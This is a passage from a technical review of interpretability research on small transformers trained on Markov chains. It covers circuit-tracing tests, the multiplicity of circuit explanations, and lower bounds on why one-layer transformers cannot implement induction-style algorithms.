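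The 2-Mem circuit, which Gibson and colleagues traced in a network trained on 32 chains, has a more serious problem. It performs poorly on its own in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, and reproducing those networks' predictions takes many more edges. Yet replacing the task vector in these networks still makes them predict according to the donor's chain.

The two results are compatible because they come from tests of different claims. Task-vector patching leaves every edge in place, so it can show that Att2's output identifies the chain, but it can't show which edges are enough to build the vector or turn it into a prediction.

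The poor performance may be because these networks really do spread the computation over more edges. The network with 128 chains is above K1*, so it would normally have gone through a 2-Gen phase first, and parts of the 2-Gen circuit might still contribute. This explanation is less likely for the network with 64 chains, which is below the threshold.

The averages might also cause the problem. When a network stores more chains, their task vectors lie closer together, so MLP2 may make larger errors on averaged inputs, which never occur in normal operation. Patching avoids this because the network produced the donor's task vector itself. Repeating the circuit test with vectors from other sequences instead of averages would help separate the two explanations.

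In the abstract of their paper's first version, Gibson and colleagues called their result "a complete mechanistic characterization" of in-context learning in these transformers. A later version omits "complete". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the edges they identified for 2-Mem account for the network with 32 chains but not for those with 64 and 128.

### How the replacement changes the score

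Miller and colleagues showed how much a circuit's score can depend on the details of the test. Their main example was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had traced by hand in GPT-2. The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the correct name to the other name in the sentence:

score = (circuit's preference for the correct name / full model's preference) × 100%

A score of 100% means that the circuit favors the correct name as strongly as the full model does. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors it more strongly, and a negative score means that the circuit favors the wrong name.

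Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% when they replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences that contained three different names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace vectors on edges instead of the outputs of whole heads | much higher |
| Use values from a single other sentence instead of an average | lower (statistically significant only when replacing whole heads) |
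| Replace vectors at every position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more sentences | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | much higher |

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

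Even the order of the arithmetic affects the percentage of the full model's preference that a circuit recovers. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The circuit is too weak on one sentence and too strong on the other, and these errors partly cancel in the 89% figure. Miller and colleagues found large differences between sentences in the real circuit too, so they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

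They also studied small transformers whose correct circuits were known, because a compiler had translated a program into their weights. One of these models calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in this model, from the input to an attention block, matters only because it carries the position of each character. Replacing the vector on this edge with one from another input changes nothing, since the positions are the same in every input. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions, and the model fails. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit only when the test uses zeros.

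Miller and colleagues found that three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit in such models perfectly when both the searches and the definition of the correct circuit used replacement values from other inputs. Earlier researchers had concluded that none of the methods fully recovered it, but their searches used values from other inputs while their "correct" circuit included edges that matter only when zeros replace their vectors. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement is part of the definition of the task. For GPT-2, they suggest using zeros to include the mechanism that predicts a name should come next, and averages to find only the mechanism that selects between the names.

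Gibson and colleagues also averaged separately at each position in the Markov networks, so the replacement preserves anything that all sequences share there, such as the length of the context. If an edge outside the circuit carried information about the length, the batch average would still supply it after the edge was cut. The traced circuits therefore show how predictions at a given position depend on the states in the sequence, but they may leave out edges that adjust the predictions to the position.

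The error rates in later work by Geng and colleagues suggest that values from other prompts are better replacements than averages or zeros. The number of test inputs also matters, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They count a set of attention heads as sufficient if swapping the heads' outputs changes the model's answer as intended in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Researchers usually estimate this share on a fixed batch of prompts, so if they test many sets of heads, one may pass by luck.

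He and colleagues measured how often this happens when the best set is actually half a percentage point below the threshold. The usual method wrongly accepted a set 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000. They recommend stating the claim and the threshold in advance, then adding new prompts until the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of a false claim below 5%. Their version of this procedure made no false claims in 3,600 tests of this kind. Halving a circuit's distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

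### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass even a well-designed test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

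Researchers deleted different combinations of neurons and connections from a small network that computes XOR, and checked whether the rest of the network still computed it. It did in 85 cases. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. This gave more than 45,000 possible explanations of a network with seven neurons outside its input layer.

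Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. XOR can be computed, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two such formulas and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activity to represent a different intermediate result and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

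The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

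These counts probably overstate the problem for the Markov networks. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise) and two possible answers, so a circuit can easily get every answer right. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that have no effect. Gibson and colleagues required a circuit to match ten probabilities at each position in hundreds of sequences, which should rule out many more candidates. But they tested only circuits close to their own.

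He and colleagues compared circuits across networks. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update their hidden units after each one. The networks had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and all 30 did so with 100% accuracy.

To find the units that stored this information, He and colleagues copied unit activity from one run to another. Suppose a network has read 100, which contains an odd number of 1s, and is about to read 010. It should then report an even number of 1s. If the researchers first copy in the activity of the right units from a run on 110, which contains an even number of 1s, the network should report an odd number instead. The smallest set that worked in more than 90% of cases had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

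Similar differences appeared in language models on the IOI task. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seeds, needed two each. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three.

The size of the smallest circuit is a crude measure, however, because it can differ between models that use the same algorithm. If the best pair of heads works 91% of the time in one model and 89% in another, a threshold of 90% gives the first model a circuit of two heads and the second a larger one, even if the two models work in almost the same way. He and colleagues saw such jumps in size during training. In one recurrent network, the smallest circuit shrank from four units to three while accuracy stayed at 100%.

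They also found a case in which the smallest circuit was unique. At the 90% threshold, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient in each of the five retrained models. Such claims take far more work to establish than sufficiency. In tests on seven larger language models, He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some set of a given size was sufficient, but between 100,000 and 300,000 to show that no pair of heads was sufficient.

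### Attention patterns that do not show the algorithm

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers closer to the Markov networks, with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained them on sequences of two types of brackets, nested up to four levels deep. Programs usually process such sequences with a stack, a list that holds each opening bracket until it is closed. The last bracket on the list determines which closing bracket is allowed next.

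Other researchers had found attention heads that seemed to follow this method by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues' networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied with the random seed. On one test sequence, pairs of networks from a set of 40 differed by about 2.2 on average, on a measure where random patterns differ by 2.85.

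Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention in its second layer. The first layer has to give each bracket a vector that depends on its type and nesting depth. The second layer can then add up contributions from all the brackets, chosen so that an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out. After [, only the contribution of [ is left, and the MLP can use it to predict ]. The sum contains the same brackets as the stack would, but the attention weights don't show this.

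The differences between solutions matter outside the training data. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times longer than those in training, many networks made more errors. Accuracy was lower in networks where matching brackets did not cancel out well. Wen and colleagues improved accuracy by training networks to give the same predictions with and without extra matched brackets at the start.

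### Replies to these objections

Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one part of a network in isolation, but note that their results do not contradict work on whole circuits. Gibson and colleagues backed up the attention patterns with cuts and task-vector patching. Causal tests like these can rule out an explanation that only looks plausible, but more than one explanation may pass. Méloux and colleagues found many that passed their causal tests.

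They discuss three ways to respond. Researchers could use stricter criteria that require an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They could require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Or they could accept more than one explanation, as long as each predicts what the network will do and how to change it. The task-vector account of 2-Mem does well by this last standard, because it correctly predicts the output for a combination of chain and current state that the researchers choose.

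Another reply is that networks trained from different random seeds might converge on the same solution. Whether they do depends on the architecture and the task. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only the type and level of each bracket, the average difference between attention patterns fell from about 2.2 to 0.24. Gibson and colleagues measured induction attention in networks with 16 different seeds. Well above K1*, the networks consistently formed an induction head, and few networks at any K ended up with something in between. This is good evidence that the attention pattern is reproducible, but it does not show whether the information takes the same route through the MLPs.

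The algorithm a circuit implements may matter more than its route through the network. An induction head can form with or without MLP1, so the same description of what it computes can apply to both kinds of network, even though their edges differ. Claims about the algorithm still need evidence from inside the network, because predictions alone can't show whether it uses an induction head.

### Which claims about the Markov circuits hold up

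| Claim | Main evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| In the standard network, 2-Gen uses an induction head | attention patterns across seeds, tracing | well supported |
| In 2-Mem, Att2's output tells the network which chain it is reading | task-vector patching, including with 64 and 128 chains | well supported |
| The induction head gets its inputs through MLP1 | tracing with 1,024 chains | supported for the traced network, but not a requirement for induction heads |
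| The traced edges are sufficient for 2-Mem | cutting all other edges | supported with 32 chains, but not with 64 or 128 |
| No other set of edges would work as well | adding or removing single edges | largely untested |

The best-supported claims are about what the network computes and where the result appears. They rest on several kinds of evidence and do not depend on a threshold for including edges. The exact lists of edges are less certain, because they come from particular networks and one choice of replacement values.

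This graph is small enough that testing every possible circuit could show whether other sets of edges would work as well. If each test took a hundredth of a second, testing all 8.4 million circuits would take about a day per network. The result would still apply only to that network and that method of replacement.

Tracing also can't establish that two layers are necessary. Because the 2-Mem circuit uses both attention blocks and both MLPs, Gibson and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer is the smallest that can produce all four algorithms. But the circuit shows only how a two-layer network does the task. A one-layer network might do it another way, and ruling that out takes a mathematical proof.

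## Why one layer is not enough

### The one-layer experiment

All but one of the variants that Gibson and colleagues trained went through all four phases. The exception had a single layer, and in 100,000 training steps it learned 1-Gen and 1-Mem but neither of the two algorithms that use pairs.

The network still memorised chains in its 1-Mem phase, but it never learned 2-Gen, which stores nothing about individual chains. A shortage of weights alone is unlikely to explain this, because it should have affected memorising most, which requires storing the chains.

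The one-layer network trained for only a tenth as long as the main experiment, so it might have learned more with further training, although all the other variants had shown all four phases in that time. Removing a layer also removes both an attention block and an MLP, so the comparison does not show which of them the network lacked. Training can also fail to find a solution that exists, as it did for one of Makkuva and colleagues' one-layer networks.

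### What a single attention step leaves out

To estimate what follows an A, 2-Gen has to relate three positions: the current one, an earlier A, and the position right after that earlier A. An attention score relates only two, the position of the query and the position of the key. In the first layer, each of these holds only its own state. With s(i) for the state at position i, the output of a one-layer network's attention block at position n is

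Att1(n) = [sum over i of e^score(s(n), s(i), n − i) · v(s(i))] / [sum over i of e^score(s(n), s(i), n − i)]

Each term depends on the current state, one other state s(i) and the distance between them, but not on s(i − 1), the state before s(i).

Swapping the first two states of the earlier example BACABABA gives ABCABABA. The C at position 3 follows an A in the first context and a B in the second, so 2-Gen's probability that C comes next falls from 0.333 to 0.167. But position 8 gives this C the same score and reads the same value from it in both contexts. The contexts differ only in the order of A and B at positions 1 and 2, so if the scores ignore distance, the attention output is identical in both, and any MLP after it also gives the same output.

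Adding more heads does not solve this problem, because the heads in one layer work in parallel. One head could copy the previous state while another averages the whole context, but the second head would still average single states, because it reads the embeddings and not the first head's output. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) describes a similar earlier result, in which a single attention layer can find two numbers in a list that add up to zero (modulo a large number), but not three.

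A second attention layer solves the problem by splitting the comparison into two steps. The first brings s(i − 1) to position i, and the second compares it with the current state or averages over the resulting pairs. The steps must happen in this order because a network cannot match or average pairs before it has formed them.

### Which blocks each algorithm needs

Gibson and colleagues infer from the 2-Mem circuit that "a two-layer transformer is the minimal transformer necessary to recapitulate distinct algorithmic regimes". They must mean all four phases, since the one-layer network also had two distinct regimes.

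| Algorithm | First attention | First MLP | Second attention | Second MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | averages states | computes the prediction | not needed | not needed |
| 1-Mem | averages states | identifies the chain and looks up the prediction | not needed | not needed |
| 2-Gen | copies the previous state | not needed | matches and averages | computes logarithms |
| 2-Mem | copies the previous state | encodes the pair | averages the codes | looks up the prediction |

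2-Gen alone would not justify the claim, because it needs two attention blocks but no MLP between them. The network that Edelman and colleagues built by hand has no MLPs. In *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024), Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one head per layer and vectors of 3S + 2 numbers, where S is the number of states. For ten states, that is 32 numbers, half the width of Gibson and colleagues' network. The network in *Transformers on Markov Data* outputs the exact frequencies of the states that followed the current one. It can do this without an MLP because it replaces the final softmax with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. With an ordinary softmax, the network would need to compute logarithms, as the second MLP in the table does.

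The entries for 1-Mem come from the one-layer network. That network learned 1-Mem, yet the 1-Mem circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced in a two-layer network uses both MLPs and an edge from Att2. A traced circuit can therefore use blocks that its algorithm does not require, so the 2-Mem circuit's use of all four blocks does not by itself show that 2-Mem needs two layers.

2-Mem needs a nonlinear step both before and after the averaging, first to encode the pairs and then to combine the average with the current state. A one-layer network stops after the first MLP, when the circuit has encoded the latest pair at each position but has not yet averaged these codes over the context.

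This argument has a gap, because attention can use distance. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that a single head can combine the last k states into one vector that preserves their order. An MLP could then recover the pairs from that vector. Even a few pairs can be enough to recognise a chain. In the earlier example of a staying chain and a switching chain, four equal states in a row favour the staying chain by 9³ = 729 to 1. A one-layer network could therefore approximate 2-Mem from the most recent states.

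In principle, a single attention layer could pack the whole context into one vector, and the MLP could then do all the counting. But the vector has limited precision, and each additional state takes up more of its digits. An argument that one layer is too few therefore has to account for how much information the vector can hold.

### A lower bound on the size of one-layer transformers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved such a limit. In their task, the network must output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision does this correctly for every sequence of n tokens from a three-symbol alphabet. Then

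h · m · p ≥ (n − 1) / (2C)

for some constant C. The product on the left must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. A two-layer transformer can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n. If the sequences become twice as long, the lower bound for one layer doubles, while two layers need only a constant number of extra bits.

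The proof starts from a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits, f = (f₁, …, f_k), and Bob has a position i\* in that string. Alice, who doesn't know i\*, sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at position i\*.

Alice's message needs at least k bits. With k = 3, there are eight possible strings but only four possible two-bit messages, so at least two strings must share a message. These strings differ in some position, and if Bob holds that position, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one.

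Sanford and colleagues show that Alice and Bob could solve INDEX using a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. For example, if Alice has f = (1, 0, 1) and Bob has i\* = 2, the right answer is 0. They combine their inputs into one sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, which both know is there.

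| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Known to | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The last token is a question mark, and the only earlier question mark is at position 3. The token after it is 0, which is f₂. So a transformer that solves the induction task must output the answer to INDEX at position 7.

Bob cannot run the transformer alone, because he doesn't know Alice's tokens. But attention combines positions only by adding, so Alice can summarise her part of the sum. The query always comes from the final question mark, so she can calculate her own tokens' scores without knowing Bob's tokens.

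Suppose each of a head's values is a single number and its scores don't depend on position. The exponentiated scores for a 0, a 1 and a question mark are 1, 2 and 4, and their values are 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

| | Alice's tokens (1, 0, 1) | Bob's tokens and the final one (0, ?, 0, ?) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentiated scores | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Sum of exponentiated score × value | 4 | 24 | 28 |

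The head's output is 28/15, or about 1.87. To let Bob calculate it, Alice sends the weighted average of her values, 4/5 = 0.8, and the logarithm of her total, ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Bob recovers her two sums from these numbers and adds his own.

If Alice's string were (1, 1, 0), her sums would still be 5 and 4. Bob would calculate the same output, but the right answer for i\* = 2 would be 1. A transformer with only this head must therefore fail on one of the two sequences. A head whose scores or values depend on position could distinguish these strings. But solving the task requires distinguishing all 2^k strings, and the size of Alice's message limits how many she can distinguish.

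In general, for each head, Alice sends m numbers for her weighted average and one for the logarithm. Sanford and colleagues show that if she rounds each number to within 2^(−3p), Bob's result is accurate to within 2^(−p), which is enough for a transformer with p bits of precision. The message then has at most C·h·m·p bits. Since INDEX requires at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, the bound follows.

### Why MLPs do not change the bound

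The proof limits what Alice sends but not how much she or Bob can compute. An MLP before the attention block works on one token at a time, so Alice can apply it to her tokens and Bob to his. Sanford and colleagues allow queries, keys and values to be any functions of a token and its position, which covers such an MLP of any size. An MLP after the attention block takes only the vector at the last position as input, which Bob already has, so he can apply the MLP himself. Peng and colleagues make the same point about their own proof.

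The method fails with a second attention layer. In a two-layer induction head, the first layer copies the question mark from position 3 to position 4, which provides the information about the previous state that a single attention step lacks. The second-layer key at position 4 then depends on Bob's token, so Alice can no longer calculate her share of the sum from her own tokens alone.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that, for any equal split of N input bits between Alice and Bob, there is a two-layer transformer whose output they cannot calculate without exchanging at least N/2 bits. The transformer's width and precision grow only logarithmically with N. A short message that would let them calculate the output of any one-layer transformer is therefore not enough for every two-layer transformer.

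### From copying to frequencies

The theorem is about copying the most recent match exactly, whereas 2-Gen averages over all matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* still cites the theorem as showing that a one-layer transformer cannot compute such averages unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer one. The proof supports this reading because, in every sequence it uses, the final question mark has only one earlier match, so averaging over all matches gives the same result as copying the most recent one.

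The argument also holds if a network's probabilities are slightly off. With ten states and one match, 2-Gen assigns a probability of 2/11 to the state that followed the match and 1/11 to every other state. If the network came within 1/22 of both probabilities, Bob could still tell whether the answer was 0 or 1.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved a bound for averages directly, though for predictions that match several previous symbols instead of one. Their proof uses another communication problem, in which Alice and Bob each have a string of bits and must find out whether both have a 1 in the same place. If Alice has (1, 0, 1) and Bob has (0, 1, 1), the sequence is 2 1 0 2 0 1 2 1 1 2 1. Each 2 is followed by one of Alice's bits and then one of Bob's, except the last, which is followed only by a 1 that ends the sequence.

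The transformer must estimate how often a 1 followed earlier occurrences of 2 1. Here, that happened in one case out of two. The frequency is above zero only if Alice and Bob share a 1, so a sufficiently accurate estimate solves the problem. For a sequence of length T, H heads and vectors of d numbers, the result is

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

The heads and the width appear in separate terms here, while Sanford and colleagues multiply them, so extra heads are less useful here. With vectors of 64 numbers of 16 bits each, going from one head to eight multiplies the left side of Sanford and colleagues' bound by eight, but raises the left side of this one only from 1,058 to 1,282. The bounds differ because Alice combines the outputs of all the heads into one vector before she sends it.

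### Whether the bounds rule out the trained network

Both bounds describe how the required size grows, but the one-layer network that Gibson and colleagues trained had to handle only 256 states. With one head, 64 numbers per vector and 16 bits of precision, its h·m·p is 1,024. This exceeds the theorem's minimum, which is (256 − 1)/2 = 127.5 even with C = 1. Alice's rounding makes C at least 3, so the minimum is actually 42.5 or less.

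The table shows when each bound would exclude a network of this size. It includes a theorem by Peng and colleagues about combining facts, such as inferring that Alan Turing was born in the UK from the statements that he was born in London and that London is in the UK. In this theorem, there are n people, n cities and n countries.

| Bound | Condition for success | Left side for this network | Excludes this network when |
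|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues | h·m·p ≥ (n − 1)/(2C) | 1,024 | n is above 6,145 (with C = 3) |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3 | 1,058 | T is above 3,174 |
| Peng and colleagues | H(d + 1)p ≥ n·log₂ n | 1,040 | n is 145 or more |

A harder task for Alice and Bob would not help at this sequence length, because Alice could always send Bob all 255 earlier states. With ten possible states, that takes about 847 bits, so no task on these sequences can require a longer message. The message in the proof has more than 1,024 bits for this network, so no argument of this kind can rule the network out.

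The bound of Sanford and colleagues is also a worst-case bound, since a network that fails on a single sequence has not solved their task. The sequences in the proof are unusual. In the Markov data, the current state has normally occurred about 25 times by the end of a sequence, not just once before. A one-layer network could therefore fail on the sequences in the proof and still predict well on typical ones.

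Peng and colleagues bound the average error on their task. If n·log₂ n exceeds H(d + 1)p by R, the network answers at least a fraction R/(3n·log₂ n) of random questions incorrectly. For a network of this size and n = 200, this bound is about 11%. But their task requires looking up one fact and using the answer to look up another, so the bound does not apply to Markov chains.

The theorems therefore leave open whether some setting of the one-layer network's weights would produce 2-Gen or 2-Mem on 256 states. They also assume a much more powerful network than the one Gibson and colleagues trained, since they allow any function after the attention block, while the actual MLP had 256 hidden neurons. To count pairs over the whole context, that MLP would have had to recover hundreds of states from a single vector of 64 numbers. This makes such a solution implausible, but the argument against this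 network rests on the order of operations and on its failure to learn either algorithm in training.

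## How the minimum depth changes with the task and the architecture

The argument that one layer is too few for 2-Gen applies to one task and one design of attention. Changing either can lower or raise the number of layers a network needs.

### Keys that already contain the previous state

In an ordinary transformer, a first-layer key describes only the state at its own position. Olsson and colleagues altered some of their language models so that each head used the key

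α·k(i) + (1 − α)·k(i − 1)

where k(i) is the ordinary key at position i and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. At α = 0, the key at each position describes the previous state. In the context BACABABA, the final A then matches positions 3, 5 and 7, and the head reads C, B and B from them, just as the second layer of a statistical induction head does. With these keys, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning that ordinary models show only with two or more layers.

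Sanford and colleagues' lower bound does not cover this design, because mixed keys make the scores of Alice's tokens depend on Bob's as well. The first attention step is also unnecessary if the network receives pairs of states directly, as in Gibson and colleagues' reduced model.

Training may not produce an induction head even when the keys make one possible. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained small attention-only networks on strings that repeat a random block of six letters four times. A one-layer network with mixed keys reached a loss of 1.24 per letter, and a two-layer network reached 1.40. Both losses are well above the 0.7 to 0.8 that even a perfect predictor would have because it can't foresee the first block.

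On strings that began with two different blocks, the two-layer network had a loss of 0.73 if the string then repeated the first block and 6.42 if it repeated the second. The one-layer network's losses were 0.99 and 0.73. Two of its heads mostly copied the letter five places back, which gives the right answer without any matching because every block has six letters.

Some look-ups need only one layer even with ordinary keys. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* considers a task in which the last token specifies a position and the network must output the symbol at that position. One layer whose width grows only logarithmically with sequence length is enough, because the query can encode the requested position and each key can encode its own.

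Checking whether brackets are balanced is harder. With two types of bracket nested at most two deep, a one-layer transformer's number of heads times its width must grow almost in proportion to the sequence length. A recurrent network of fixed size can do the task because it only has to remember which brackets are open. In experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was almost perfect on sequences of up to 100 brackets but struggled with longer ones, while two-layer transformers of width 64 were almost perfect up to 400. The lower bound on size does not explain why the one-layer network had trouble learning the task, since the minimum width it gives for length 400 is far below 256.

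### Two heads in one layer

A second head can sometimes replace a second layer. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained networks on a symbolic version of indirect object identification (IOI). Each sequence has a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker. The network must give the name that occurred only once, so the answer after "John Mary John" is "Mary".

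The networks had no MLPs or layer normalisation, and their vectors had only eight numbers. A one-layer network with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, but one with two heads of half the size, and so the same number of weights, solved the task perfectly. There are six names and only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60. The result shows that a one-layer network can represent a solution and that training can find it, but the network was not tested on new sequences.

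To see what each head contributes, Adhikari compared its output with the vectors for the two names. The first head's output was closest to their sum, and the second head's was closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two gives

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The match is only approximate, because the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

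A simplified version shows why this takes two heads. Suppose that every head treats all names alike and either raises or lowers the score of each name it attends to. One head divides its attention equally between the first two names and raises them. The other attends to the third name and lowers it by half as much as full attention would raise it. After "John Mary John", the scores are:

| | Mary | John | Each absent name |
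|---|---|---|---|
| Head that adds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head that subtracts | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A single head of this kind fails whether it raises or lowers the scores of the names it attends to. Let its attention weights on the three names be w₁, w₂ and w₃. If it raises the scores, choosing Mary after "John Mary John" requires w₂ > w₁ + w₃, but choosing Mary after "Mary John John" requires w₁ > w₂ + w₃. These conditions cannot both hold. If it lowers the scores, Mary can score higher than John, but the four absent names score higher than both.

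In the simplified version, the third name is always the repeated one, so the subtracting head can find it by position and neither head has to compare names. Adhikari describes the trained network's second head as also attending to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a one-layer network, that can only be true on average over many sequences. The final marker always produces the same query, so the ratio between the attention weights on the first two names cannot depend on the third name.

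The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small is much longer, with 26 heads in seven groups. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", some heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Later heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of another set of heads so that they avoid "John" and copy "Mary". These stages cannot share a layer because each reads what the previous one wrote.

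Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because the models learn many tasks at once. The experiment is weak evidence for this because GPT-2 has to identify the repeated name in sentences whose wording varies, whereas the symbolic template always puts that name in the same place.

Adhikari also trained a network with two layers and one head in each. The heads could have worked independently, as if they were side by side in one layer, but the trained network depended on the connection between the layers. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. Induction heads, by contrast, depend mainly on composition through keys.

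A trained network does not always use its extra layer. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), some two-layer networks with one head per layer learned to sort in a single stage, so their second layer could be removed without loss. Others, differing only in random seed, used both layers. Only the networks that used both layers could sort long lists. With two heads per layer, however, every network sorted in a single stage and still handled longer lists.

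### Chains that depend on several earlier states

In a chain of order k, the next state depends on the last k states instead of only the current one. The counterpart of 2-Gen for such a chain finds earlier occurrences of the same k states in the same order and counts which states followed.

Edelman and colleagues' experiments suggested that two-layer networks need more heads as k grows. But Rajaraman and colleagues trained for longer, on networks that included MLPs and layer normalisation, and found that two layers with only one head each learned chains of order up to 4. Three layers, also with one head each, learned chains of order 8, the highest they tried.

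They also worked out two ways a network could represent the solution. Without MLPs or layer normalisation, k heads in the first layer can each copy the state from a different distance, and a head in the second layer can find places where all k states match. A network with one head per layer can instead collect the states in stages. The first layer combines each position with the one before it, the second combines this pair with the pair two positions back, and so on, with each layer doubling the number of states collected.

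Stacking heads is therefore far more efficient than placing them side by side, since six layers with one head each collect 63 previous states, while six heads in one layer collect only six. Both designs need one more layer to do the matching. The layer count in Rajaraman and colleagues' theorem for the stacked design omits this layer, but their lower bound shows that it is necessary.

MLPs and layer normalisation remove the dependence on k. In the table, S is the number of possible states.

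| Design | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, heads side by side | 2 | k | (k + 2)S + k + 1 |
| Attention only, heads stacked | ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1 | 1 | at most 2k(S + 1) + S |
| With MLPs and layer normalisation, by Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | proportional to S |
| With MLPs and layer normalisation, by *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 2 | 6S + 3 |
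| With MLPs and layer normalisation, by *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 |

The last three designs all store several states in one vector by giving them different weights. Take k = 2 and two states, with A represented by (1, 0) and B by (0, 1). The code for two consecutive states gives the older one three times the weight of the newer one:

code = (3 × older + 1 × newer) / 4

An attention head can give the earlier of two adjacent tokens three times the weight of the later one if its score depends only on distance and is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher for the token one step further back. If the weights were equal, AB and BA would have the same code.

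To predict what follows AB, the network has to find earlier positions that came right after AB. The table compares the code for AB with the code of every possible pair.

| Pair | Code | Dot product with the code for AB | Dot product after scaling both codes to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.949 |
| AB | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.625 | 1 |
| BA | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| BB | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.316 |

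The ordinary dot product of AB with AA is higher than that of AB with itself, so attention would favour the wrong positions. Layer normalisation corrects this by giving all the codes the same length, so that AB scores 1 and AA scores 0.949. This gap is small, so the network has to multiply the scores by about 78 to give AB an advantage of 4. The gap shrinks as k grows, which is one reason these designs need more precise numbers for longer dependencies.

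Each position n needs two codes: u(n), which describes the states at positions n and n − 1 and supplies the query, and v(n), which describes the two states before position n and supplies the key. Rajaraman and colleagues compute one code in the first layer and the other in the second, then match them in the third. Since neither computation uses the other's result, *What One Cannot, Two Can* computes both in the first layer with one head for each, which removes a layer but requires an extra head.

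The design with one head per layer computes only v(n) with attention and lets MLP1 work out u(n). For k = 2, with e(n) for the vector that represents the state at position n,

u(n) = ¼·e(n) + 3·v(n) − 9/4·e(n − 2)

Suppose that the last three states are B, A and B. Then v(n) is the code for BA, (0.25, 0.75). The oldest state always has most of the weight, so the MLP can identify it as B by checking which entry is above one half. The formula then gives

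(0, 0.25) + (0.75, 2.25) − (0, 2.25) = (0.75, 0.25)

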